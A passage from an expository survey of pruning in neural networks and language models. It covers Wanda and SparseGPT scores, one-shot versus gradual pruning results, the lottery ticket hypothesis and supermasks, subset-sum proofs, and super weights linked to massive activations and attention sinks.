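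*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, which drops the off-diagonal entries of XᵀX. The estimated squared error from removing a weight is then w²‖xᵢ‖², where xᵢ lists the values of input *i* over all the calibration tokens. Taking the square root gives Wanda's score, |w| × ‖xᵢ‖. For example, a weight of 2.0 whose input has a norm of 0.01 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 whose input has a norm of 5 scores 0.5. Wanda therefore removes the larger weight, whereas magnitude pruning would remove the smaller one. Such cases arise in practice because some features in large language models have values about 100 times larger than typical ones.

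Wanda needs no gradients and does not change the remaining weights. For LLaMA-7B, computing its scores took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Sun and colleagues found that one calibration sequence worked nearly as well as 128, with perplexities of 7.66 and 7.26 after half the weights were removed.

Much of this advantage over magnitude comes from which weights are compared. Pruning LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity by magnitude gave a perplexity of 17.29 when all the weights in a layer were ranked together, but 8.86 when weights were ranked only against others that share the same input. These weights have the same input norm, so Wanda and magnitude rank them in the same order. Magnitude pruning therefore fails on language models largely because it compares weights whose inputs differ greatly in size.

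### How far one-shot pruning goes

One-shot pruning removes all the chosen weights at once, with no further training. For LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues report a perplexity of 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT, up from 5.68 for the intact model. LLaMA-65B's perplexity rose from 3.56 to 4.57 with either method, almost the same proportional increase. But its average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda, while the 7B model's fell from 60.0% to 54.2%.

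Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, looked for the point at which performance starts to fall sharply. They call this point essential sparsity and define it as the level at which a model is still within 1% of its unpruned score, but removing slightly more weights takes it below that. Using magnitude alone, they could typically remove 30–50% of the weights of BERT and OPT language models before reaching it. After pruning, they fine-tuned the remaining weights on each task, which gave the models a chance to recover. Bigger models could not always lose a larger share of their weights. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, essential sparsity was about 60% for BERT-base but 40% for OPT-1.3B, which has roughly ten times as many parameters.

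Better scores only slightly change the sparsity at which models collapse. According to *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025), models pruned with SparseGPT and Wanda stay stable up to about 60% sparsity and then collapse. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports a similar limit for magnitude and activation-based scores on LLaMA-2-13B, and finds that SparseGPT's adjustments to the remaining weights make the decline less severe. In Sun and colleagues' results, adjusting the remaining weights did not improve Wanda at 50% sparsity, but at 70% it reduced perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65. We would expect this if interactions between weights matter more as fewer weights are left to compensate.

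### Pruning with further training

The best results of 2026 come from removing weights gradually and training the model as it shrinks. The table gives LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is 5.47 before pruning. The figures for one-shot pruning and for gradual pruning with a small trained subset come from Randrianantenaina and colleagues, and the rest come from Jang and colleagues.

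| Method | Training tokens | 70% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, one-shot | none | 77 | 6,477 | 9,558 | 124,000 |
| SparseGPT, one-shot | none | 28 | 1,369 | 5,075 | 15,100 |
| Gradual, training a small subset of the weights | 67 million | 10.99 | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
| Gradual, training all remaining weights | 67 million | 12.58 | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
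| SparseGPT, then training | 524 million | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| Gradual, training all remaining weights | 524 million | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

The collapse beyond 60% is therefore a limit of one-shot pruning, not a limit on how few weights a working language model can have. One-shot pruning without adjustments tests whether the remaining weights are sufficient at their existing values. Experiments that include training test a different claim, because the remaining weights can change to compensate for the removed ones.

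Training also accounts for most of the recovery. Jang and colleagues removed 90% of the weights by magnitude in a single step, which wrecks the model, then trained the rest on 524 million tokens. This brought perplexity down to 13.18, compared with 11.60 for their best method. Randrianantenaina and colleagues instead removed weights gradually without any training, and perplexity at 90% sparsity rose to 463. The choice of weights matters more at extreme sparsity. At 99%, magnitude pruning followed by training gave a perplexity of 50.40, compared with 19.67 for the best method.

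It is also unclear how much a heavily pruned model still benefits from the original model's training. Jang and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B to about as many weights as OPT-125M and got a perplexity of 25.23, only slightly better than the small model's 27.60. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares pruned models with randomly initialised ones that receive the same amount of subsequent training. The pruned models start well ahead, but their advantage narrows substantially when pruning removes 62.5% or 75% of the parameters.

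### Does more training data leave less to prune?

A model that has learned more from the same number of parameters should plausibly have fewer to spare. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) provides the most direct support. It found that adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens. Pruning differs from random noise, however, because it targets the weights that seem to matter least. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) reports that for well-trained image models, 50% sparsity is worth noticeably less than a halving in size.

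Jaiswal and colleagues found the opposite. They pretrained BERT-base on between 60% and 100% of a collection of books, and the models that had seen more of the data were easier to prune. But every model trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data saw the same passages more often. The experiment shows an effect of data variety but does not test the effect of longer training.

Comparisons between released models are mixed too. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) found that two small, recent models, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, lost accuracy much faster than older and larger ones. Their size may be as good an explanation as their training data. The paper's fitted curves for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which are close in size, imply that both keep about 63% of their average score at 50% pruning, although the newer model was trained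 on several times as much text. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, pruning to 70% sparsity with SparseGPT multiplied perplexity by 4.8 for LLaMA-2-7B but by only 2.9 for Qwen3-8B, which also had far more training data. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of training data. A proper test would prune checkpoints from a single long training run.

### Which abilities fail first

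Perplexity can stay fairly low while a model loses useful abilities. With Jang and colleagues' best method, the perplexity of Qwen3-8B rose only from 6.93 to 9.00 at 70% sparsity, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 87.6% to 28.1%. At 90% sparsity, GSM8K accuracy was 2.4%. Accuracy on factual questions without answer choices fell from 25.9% to 14.4% at 70% sparsity and to 5.6% at 90%.

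In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for 5 hours of overtime. With 70% of its weights removed, the model correctly calculated the overtime rate of $12 but added it only once, so it answered $412 instead of $460. With 95% removed, it only repeated phrases from the question.

Small losses at each step may explain much of this collapse. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves about 90% of five-step problems, but only about 29% if its accuracy per step falls to 78%. The final score could therefore fall this far even if the weights behind arithmetic are not especially fragile. Reasoning also does not always suffer first. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that models with individual weights removed matched the original models on reasoning benchmarks in most cases, whereas removing whole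 blocks tends to make chains of reasoning incoherent.

Sengupta and colleagues seem to reach a conflicting conclusion. They model the score after removing a share *r* of the parameters as

score = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

and find an exponent α of 0.22 for reasoning, 0.73 for language modelling and 2.42 for question answering. With their fitted values of P₀, a model at 50% pruning keeps 82% of its reasoning score but only 27% of its question-answering score. They suggest that pruning harms the retrieval of specific information more than logical problem-solving.

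A simpler explanation is the format of the tasks. Their reasoning tasks are multiple-choice, so even a ruined model gets some answers right. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 90% sparsity with Wanda, perplexity reached 6,477, but the model still averaged 33% accuracy on seven such tasks, compared with 60% before pruning. The question-answering task, CoQA, requires the model to write its own answers about a passage in the prompt, so forgotten facts can't be the main reason its score collapses. Sengupta and colleagues also tested a mixture-of-experts model and found an exponent of 3.53 for CoQA but only 0.52 for a multiple-choice question-answering task. Models seem to lose the ability to produce a correct answer well before they lose the ability to recognise one.

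### The top of the ranking

Pruning experiments provide little evidence that the highest-scoring weights are the most important ones in the model. A method that removes half the weights only has to identify the bottom half, so reversing the order of the top half would leave the mask, and therefore the perplexity, unchanged. Wanda also does not rank weights across the whole network, because it compares each weight only with others that feed the same output.

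The formulas are also least reliable for the weights that matter most, because they approximate the effect of small changes, and zeroing an influential weight may be a large change. Suppose the loss is (max(0, 1 − w))² and training has set *w* to 3. The gradient and curvature there are both zero, so first-order scores and Optimal Brain Damage give the weight a score of zero, yet removing it raises the loss from 0 to 1. Layer-by-layer scores can mislead for a different reason. They measure how much a layer's output changes, but later layers may dampen a large change or amplify a small one.

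Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, show how much damage pruning the wrong units can do when each unit is a whole feed-forward neuron. They score each neuron by ½E[(us)²], where *u* is its activation and *s* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. This applies the Fisher approximation to a neuron instead of a weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% of neurons in a layer typically accounted for 58.7% of the layer's total score. Removing half the neurons, including the top 1%, raised perplexity from 6.2 to more than 800,000. Removing the same number but keeping the top 1% did far less damage. Several standard pruning methods, adapted to remove half the neurons, deleted 20–42% of the top 1%. The adapted version of Wanda reached a perplexity of 989, compared with 55 for a method that protected all of the top 1%.

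However, the measured concentration depends on the formula. In a separate comparison on the same model, the top 1% held 40.2% of the total when Cherilyn and Safaai averaged (us)², but only 4.9% when they averaged |us|. Squaring makes any uneven distribution look more concentrated, so the percentage alone is weak evidence that a few neurons dominate. The removal experiment is much stronger evidence.

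The top neurons also changed with the calibration text. The top groups from two different sources, such as Wikipedia, computer code or scientific papers, shared on average about 6% of their combined members. A high score may therefore identify a neuron that matters for one kind of text, which is useful to researchers looking for the weights behind a particular capability. Super weights are single weights whose removal wrecks a model on almost any text, and researchers search for them by looking for unusual spikes in the model's activations instead.

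## Searching for subnetworks that work on their own

Pruning starts from a trained network, so its success does not show whether the small network could have learned the task by itself. Experience suggested that it could not, because networks that kept only the surviving connections and were retrained from new random weights usually ended up less accurate than the full network. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that the new starting weights caused the lower accuracy.

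The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network with random starting weights θ₀ contains a much smaller subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀, where *m* is a mask, that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone for at most the same number of steps. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket because its weights happened to start at values from which it could learn.

### Train, prune, reset, repeat

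Frankle and Carbin look for tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that have the smallest magnitudes.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀ and return to step 2.

Suppose five weights start at 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.6 and 0.1, and training moves them to 1.1, −0.1, 0.4, −0.7 and 0.9. The second weight now has the smallest magnitude, so the first round removes it and returns the others to their initial values of 0.5, 0.2, −0.6 and 0.1. The last weight survives even though it started out smallest. Training affects the ticket only through the choice of mask. Each round requires a complete training run and keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so 15 rounds leave about 3.5% of the original weights.

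The first test used a fully connected network with 266,000 weights on MNIST's handwritten digits. The ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's when 13.5% of the weights remained, and fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6%, about 9,600 weights.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random starting weights. The accuracy of those networks fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights remained, whereas the tickets' accuracy did not until 2.9% remained. The gains were larger for three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The fastest tickets learned 2.5 to 3.5 times as quickly as the full networks, and the most accurate ones improved accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage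 points.

Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did, so starting close to their final values does not explain their success.

The procedure failed on deeper networks at their usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the standard rate of 0.1, a 20-layer image classifier reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but pruning produced no winning tickets under any setting Frankle and Carbin tried. At 0.01, pruning produced some, but the best reached only 89.5%. Increasing the rate gradually to 0.03 produced tickets that matched the 90.5% with 27% of the weights.

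### Starting a little later

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by resetting the surviving weights to their values at step *k*, early in the full network's training, instead of to θ₀. They call this rewinding. A rewound subnetwork has already had some training as part of the full network, so they call a successful one "matching" rather than a winning ticket.

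Frankle and colleagues connected the right choice of *k* to training noise. Training goes through the examples in random order and often alters the images at random, so two runs from the same weights end with different weights. To measure the effect, they copied a network at step *k* and trained both copies with different noise, which gave final weights W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error of the mixtures αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error among these mixtures minus the average error of W₁ and W₂. They count a network as stable if its barrier is below 2 percentage points.

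The 20-layer classifier, ResNet-20, misclassifies about 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When the two copies separated at step 0, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing, which is 90% with ten classes. The barrier was therefore about 82 points. But all the networks became stable well before the end of training, and the pruned ones usually did so earlier:

| Network | Dataset | Full network stable after | Pruned network stable after |
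|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% of training | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 3.5% |

The pruned networks could match the full networks' accuracy when trained from about the point at which they became stable. The pruned MNIST network was stable from step 0, consistent with its having winning tickets there. The lower or gradually increasing learning rates that Frankle and Carbin had needed also made the pruned networks stable from step 0. This is plausibly because a mask comes from the final weights of one run, and may not suit another run that starts from the same point but ends at a very different solution.

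Whether the choice of mask matters depends on how many weights remain. In ResNet-20, random masks matched the full network as long as they kept more than 80% of the weights. Between 80% and 13.4%, only masks from magnitude pruning did, and below 13.4% neither kind did. VGG-16 has more than 50 times as many weights for the same task, and the corresponding limits were 16.8% and 1.2%. It is therefore unremarkable for a subnetwork with a fifth of VGG-16's weights to train to full accuracy, because a random subnetwork of that size would too.

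### Signs and zeros

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) tested which features of a ticket make it work by varying one part of the procedure at a time on Frankle and Carbin's small networks. New random starting values made the tickets worse, unless each weight kept its original sign. Tickets trained as well as with their original values even when every surviving weight in a layer was set to plus or minus the same constant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training has difficulty moving weights across zero.

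Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the removed weights have to be zero. Freezing them at their starting values usually gave worse results than zeroing them. Magnitude pruning tends to remove weights that training was already shrinking, so setting them to zero completes that change, and applying the mask acts as a crude form of training. When Zhou and colleagues zeroed only the pruned weights that had shrunk and froze the other pruned weights at their starting values, the networks did as well as ordinary tickets or better.

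If so, a mask alone should improve a network whose weights have never been trained. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right by chance. A mask from magnitude pruning raised this to nearly 40%. A mask that favoured weights that ended training large and with their original sign reached 80%, or 86% when a constant replaced the weights' random magnitudes. Zhou and colleagues call such masks supermasks.

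### Learning the mask instead of the weights

Those masks still came from a trained network, but gradient descent can also learn a mask directly while the random weights stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues gave each weight an adjustable number *s* and kept the weight with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) at each step. They scaled up the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones. With weights of constant magnitude, the best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the deepest network reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3%.

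Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, argued that this random sampling makes the gradients noisy, since a wide network will almost never sample the same subnetwork twice. Their edge-popup algorithm gives each weight a score and uses the weights with the top *k*% of scores in each layer. For the weight *w* from neuron *u* to neuron *v*, the score changes by

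s ← s − η × (∂L/∂Iᵥ) × Zᵤ × w

where Iᵥ is the total input to *v*, Zᵤ is the output of *u*, and η is the step size. Selecting the top scores is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so the algorithm leaves that step out when it computes the update. Unselected weights therefore get updates too and can enter the subnetwork later.

Suppose two weights, 0.5 and −0.4, have scores of 0.50 and 0.45, and only the weight with the higher score is used. Both receive an input of 1, and ∂L/∂Iᵥ = 2, so lowering Iᵥ would reduce the loss. With η = 0.1, the first score drops by 0.10 to 0.40 and the second rises by 0.08 to 0.53. The second weight then replaces the first, which lowers Iᵥ by 0.9 without changing the value of either weight.

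On ImageNet, Ramanujan and colleagues applied this to a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights. They found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. Fully training the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. The subnetwork's accuracy depended on the starting distribution, falling to 68.0% when the weights had normally distributed magnitudes instead of constant ones.

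The best masks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is greatest at 50%. On CIFAR-10, widening the random network improved the result even when the subnetwork stayed the same size, because the search had more weights to choose from. A random seed is enough to recreate the weights, so the mask contains everything learned in the search. At one bit per weight, the mask for the Wide ResNet-50 takes about 8.6 megabytes, a tenth of what ResNet-34's weights need at 32 bits each.

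Another approach lets mask entries take values between 0 and 1 during the search. A standard version computes each entry as

m = σ((s + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

from a learned number *s* and a random number *u* between 0 and 1. When the temperature τ is high, *m* varies smoothly and gradients can reach *s*. As τ falls, nearly every entry moves close to 0 or 1. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) applies relaxed masks to the search for tickets, partly because repeated pruning and retraining takes so much computation.

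### Why a large random network contains a good small one

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof that good untrained subnetworks exist. They showed that, for any target network of limited size, a sufficiently large random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. This is the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, in which the subnetwork needs no training after the mask is applied.

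The proof builds the target one weight at a time. A random number between −1 and 1 has a probability of about ε of landing within ε of a given target weight, so finding a match takes about 1/ε random numbers, or about 100 for an error of 0.01. The mask keeps the matching number and removes the rest.

The neurons output max(0, input), so a path through one neuron transmits only positive or only negative values of *x*. The proof therefore uses two paths for each target weight, based on the identity wx = max(0, wx) − max(0, −wx). This requires an extra layer for every layer of the target.

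*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) greatly reduced the required width by approximating each target weight with a sum of several random numbers. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.25, 0.91 and −0.48. The closest single number, 0.62, is off by 0.25. But 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37, so a mask that keeps the first two paths matches the target exactly. Other subsets of the same four numbers come close to other targets, such as 0.91 − 0.48 = 0.43 for a target of 0.45, and 0.62 − 0.25 − 0.48 = −0.11 for a target of −0.10.

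A list of *n* numbers has 2ⁿ subsets. For every target between −1 and 1 to be within ε of some subset's sum, there must be at least 1/ε different sums, so *n* must be at least log₂(1/ε). Lueker's 1998 theorem shows that a random list need only be a constant factor longer than this. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore requires only about twice as many random numbers with subset sums, compared with 100 times as many with Malach and colleagues' method.

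For a target network with *l* layers of width *d*, Pensia and colleagues need a random network with 2*l* layers that is wider by a factor of about log(*dl*/ε). They also prove that two-layer networks need the factor of log(1/ε). In an experiment, they replaced each of the 397,000 weights in a trained MNIST network with a sum of numbers chosen from that weight's own list of about 21 random numbers. The network kept its accuracy of 97.19%, but finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

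Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best mask for every dataset. In a two-layer network, a mask over individual weights can also do much more than one that removes only whole neurons, which is no more powerful than training the last layer on top of random features.

Pensia and colleagues' theorem holds for all targets of a given size at once, so the same random network contains one subnetwork that recognises digits and others for different tasks, each with its own mask. Finding a supermask is therefore no evidence that the random network had any ability before the search. Later proofs cover convolutional networks, and *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) addresses attention in transformers.

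### Other starting weights, other masks

The original hypothesis is harder to defend because it concerns particular masks and particular starting weights. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that the starting weights often make no difference. When pruning removed whole channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons, the small network nearly always did as well with new random weights as with the weights left after pruning. When pruning removed individual weights, this was mostly true on CIFAR but not on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 without 60% of its convolutional weights reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning but only 74.9% when trained from new random weights.

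Liu and colleagues also tested winning tickets. They removed 80% of a ResNet-50's weights in one step and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the original starting weights gave 90.9% accuracy and new ones gave 89.7%. At 0.1, the results were 91.8% and 91.7%, a difference within the noise. The original weights therefore helped only at the lower learning rate, which produced worse networks.

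Frankle and Carbin replied that heavily over-parametrised networks can lose many weights before the starting values matter. In VGG-19, another image classifier, they used a gradually increasing learning rate and found tickets that matched the full network with as little as 1.5% of its weights. These tickets performed much worse with new starting values.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, also questioned the masks. They tested one-shot magnitude pruning with a reset to θ₀ and two methods that choose a mask before training. In one test they shuffled the mask within each layer, which preserves the number of weights per layer but destroys the pattern of connections. In another they chose masks using scrambled images with random labels. Neither change reduced accuracy after training on the real data.

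For these methods, only the share of weights kept in each layer seemed to matter. Su and colleagues therefore wrote a simple rule that keeps a larger share in early layers than in later ones, and chose the weights within each layer at random. The table gives their results for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where the full network reaches 94.62% accuracy.

| Subnetwork before retraining | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
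|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude mask, weights reset to θ₀ | 92.61% | 91.37% | 88.92% |
| Random mask with hand-set layer shares, weights at θ₀ | 92.97% | 91.60% | 89.10% |
| Magnitude mask, trained weights kept | 94.14% | 93.02% | 90.83% |
| Magnitude mask, trained weights shuffled within layers | 92.38% | 91.29% | 88.52% |

The random masks did as well as the masks from magnitude pruning when both started from θ₀. Keeping the trained weights and repeating the original learning-rate schedule gave better results, but shuffling those weights among the surviving positions removed the advantage. The advantage therefore depended on which trained value belonged to which connection, and resetting to θ₀ discards that information.

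In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2021), Frankle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about shuffled masks, and Su and colleagues note that those results extend to ImageNet. Su and colleagues used deep networks and a learning rate of 0.1. Frankle and colleagues had already found that, under these conditions, tickets reset to step 0 did no better than random ones. So these findings don't refute the claims about small networks or rewound subnetworks.

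Some more recent masks do pass the shuffling test. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that its tickets in ResNet-20 consistently outperformed versions with shuffled masks, new starting weights or inverted scores, especially at high sparsity. Its masks gave each layer roughly the same share of weights as other pruning methods did, so the advantage probably comes from which individual weights they keep.

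### What survives

Some sparse subnetworks can train alone to full accuracy, starting from the random initial values in small networks and from the values at an early training step in larger ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude from the experiments and proofs that the phenomenon exists broadly. The initial values matter much less than Frankle and Carbin first suggested, and may not matter at all in deep networks trained at standard learning rates.

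Frankle and Carbin also made a broader conjecture, which they did not test. They proposed that ordinary training succeeds because it finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, and that larger networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. If so, a few weights should come to dominate during normal training, even without pruning.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) reports a small-scale experiment in which networks learned to determine whether the number of ones at a few fixed positions in a longer string of bits was odd or even. The networks first memorised the training examples and began to answer new ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. At that transition, a sparse subnetwork replaced a dense one that generalised poorly as the source of most of the output. The weights of a small group of neurons had grown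 rapidly while those of the others slowly shrank.

This is good evidence that subnetworks can compete within one network. But the task favours a sparse solution, since only a few of the input bits matter, and the growth of a few neurons does not show that they succeeded because of lucky starting values. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, provide some evidence for luck in an artificial setting where they can identify the features the weights encode. In their networks, winning tickets corresponded to features that started close to their final form and interfered little with one another. They measured the distance between features, not weights, so this need not conflict with Frankle and Carbin's finding that ticket weights move a long way.

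Lottery tickets have not become a practical way to reduce the compute needed for training, because finding them usually requires training the full network first. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote Frankle's later view: "Today I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". They add that the idea has still influenced useful methods for vision and language models.

The search requires especially heavy computation for large language models. If each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, removing 90% of the total would take about ten complete pretraining runs. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) avoided this by starting from a pretrained BERT model. They found subnetworks that matched the full model on various language tasks with 40% to 90% of the weights removed, depending on the task. These subnetworks began with much of what BERT had already learned, so the experiment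 does not test whether random starting values can be lucky.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the choice of subnetwork matters even less when reinforcement learning adapts a pretrained language model. A random subset of parameters reliably works if it is large enough, so such a model contains many usable subnetworks rather than a single special one. The paper also notes earlier evidence that in vision models, by contrast, random subnetworks do worse than those found by iterative pruning.

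## Single weights whose removal breaks a language model

Pruning and lottery tickets suggest that a large network can usually do without any particular weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes exceptions called super weights. Setting one of them to zero in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, stopped the model from producing readable text.

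| Llama-7B | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, web text | Average accuracy, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |
| Super weight removed, its activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1% |

The 7,000 weights in the third row are the largest in the model apart from the super weight, and some of them are larger than it. Removing all 7,000 did far less harm than removing the super weight alone.

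The average understates the collapse because most of the seven tasks are multiple-choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. The damaged model gives more probability to very common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at only 9.0%. Averaged over 500 prompts, "the" became about twice as likely, full stops five times as likely and commas ten times as likely.

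### Finding the weight from two spikes

The super weights that Yu and colleagues found are all in down-projections. Entry *j* of what such a matrix writes to the residual stream is

yⱼ = Σₖ hₖWₖⱼ

where hₖ is the activation of neuron *k*. Normally, thousands of small terms contribute to the sum. But if one neuron is extremely active and its weight to entry *j* is also large, their product can outweigh everything else. An activation of 300 and a weight of 2 would contribute 600, for example, while the remaining terms might add up to 1 or 2.

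Yu and colleagues run a single prompt through the model and record the largest input and the largest output of each down-projection. In Llama-7B, both spike in layer 2 (counting from zero). The input spike is at neuron 7003 and the output spike is at dimension 3968 of the residual stream, so the super weight is the one that connects them. They remove this weight and repeat the search until the very large activations have mostly disappeared.

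This procedure needs no gradients and finds weights that a ranking by magnitude would miss. A super weight should also score highly under Wanda, but only relative to the other weights that feed the same output.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have at most three super weights. Phi-3-mini has six, which connect two neurons in different layers to the same three dimensions of the residual stream. All four in OLMo-7B write to dimension 269. Several super weights in one model may therefore contribute to the same few spikes. One of those in OLMo-7B is in layer 24 of 32, although Yu and colleagues describe super weights as always lying in an early layer. In the two instruction-tuned models they checked, the super weights were in the same places as in the original models.

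### How much of the damage the spike explains

The output spike is a massive activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes them in Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, MPT, Falcon and Phi-2 models. It defines a massive activation as one larger than 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In Llama-7B, the spike stays in the same dimension at the same size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%.

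Yu and colleagues tested whether the loss of the massive activation explains the damage by removing the super weight but restoring the activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, which they describe as recovering about 42% of the lost quality.

That figure is probably too high. On two of the seven tasks, the reported scores after restoration equal the intact model's to the second decimal place, which would be a surprising coincidence in a model that still had a perplexity of 721. On the other five tasks, restoring the activation recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. It reversed only about 10% of the increase in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on Wikipedia text.

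The massive activation thus explains part of the super weight's effect on the model, but much of the damage from removing the weight remains unexplained. The weight acts on every token, so its smaller contributions elsewhere in the text may also matter.

### From the first token to an attention sink

Massive activations usually occur on the first token, which also tends to attract far more attention than its content justifies. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, call such a token an attention sink. They cite a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

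A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to add up to 1. The head converts each token's relevance score sⱼ into a weight

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

so even a head that finds nothing relevant has to put its attention somewhere. If the first token scores 8 and 100 others score 0, the first token receives about 97% of the attention. As long as its own contribution to the average is small, the head then writes almost nothing to the stream.

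Yu and colleagues list one super weight for Llama-2-7B, in layer 1, connecting neuron 7890 to dimension 2533. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) independently traces the cause of attention sinks in this model to the same neuron and dimension.

The process begins with attention in the early layers. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, while later tokens average over several. An equal average of *n* independent values has 1/*n* of their variance. When Li and colleagues fed the model random tokens, the variance of this average was highest at the first position and fell sharply at later ones.

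In layer 1's feed-forward block, the first token's vector aligns closely with the gate weights of neuron 7890 and produces a very large value in the up-projection. The neuron responds strongly to this token and hardly at all to later ones. Most of its outgoing weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the one to dimension 2533, so that dimension of the first token's stream receives an enormous value.

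What happens next depends on normalisation. Before an attention or feed-forward part reads the stream, most current models rescale each token's vector *x* of *d* numbers to a standard size:

x → √d × x / ‖x‖

Normalisation layers rescale a token's entries, then multiply each by a learned factor. Suppose one of 4,096 entries is a spike of 1,000 and the others are all about 1. Ignoring the learned factors, rescaling reduces the spike to about 64 and the other entries to about 0.06, whereas without the spike those entries would have stayed at about 1. The next layer therefore loses most of the other information about the token. In Llama-2-7B, the entry in dimension 2533 was 263 times the average entry after normalisation in layer 2.

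Layer 2 thus receives nearly the same vector for the first token in every text. Each head computes a query vector from the current token and compares it with a key vector from each token it can attend to. Because the first token's normalised vector is almost constant, its key is too. In some heads, nearly all queries match that key well, so these heads attend mostly to the first token when no other token matches better.

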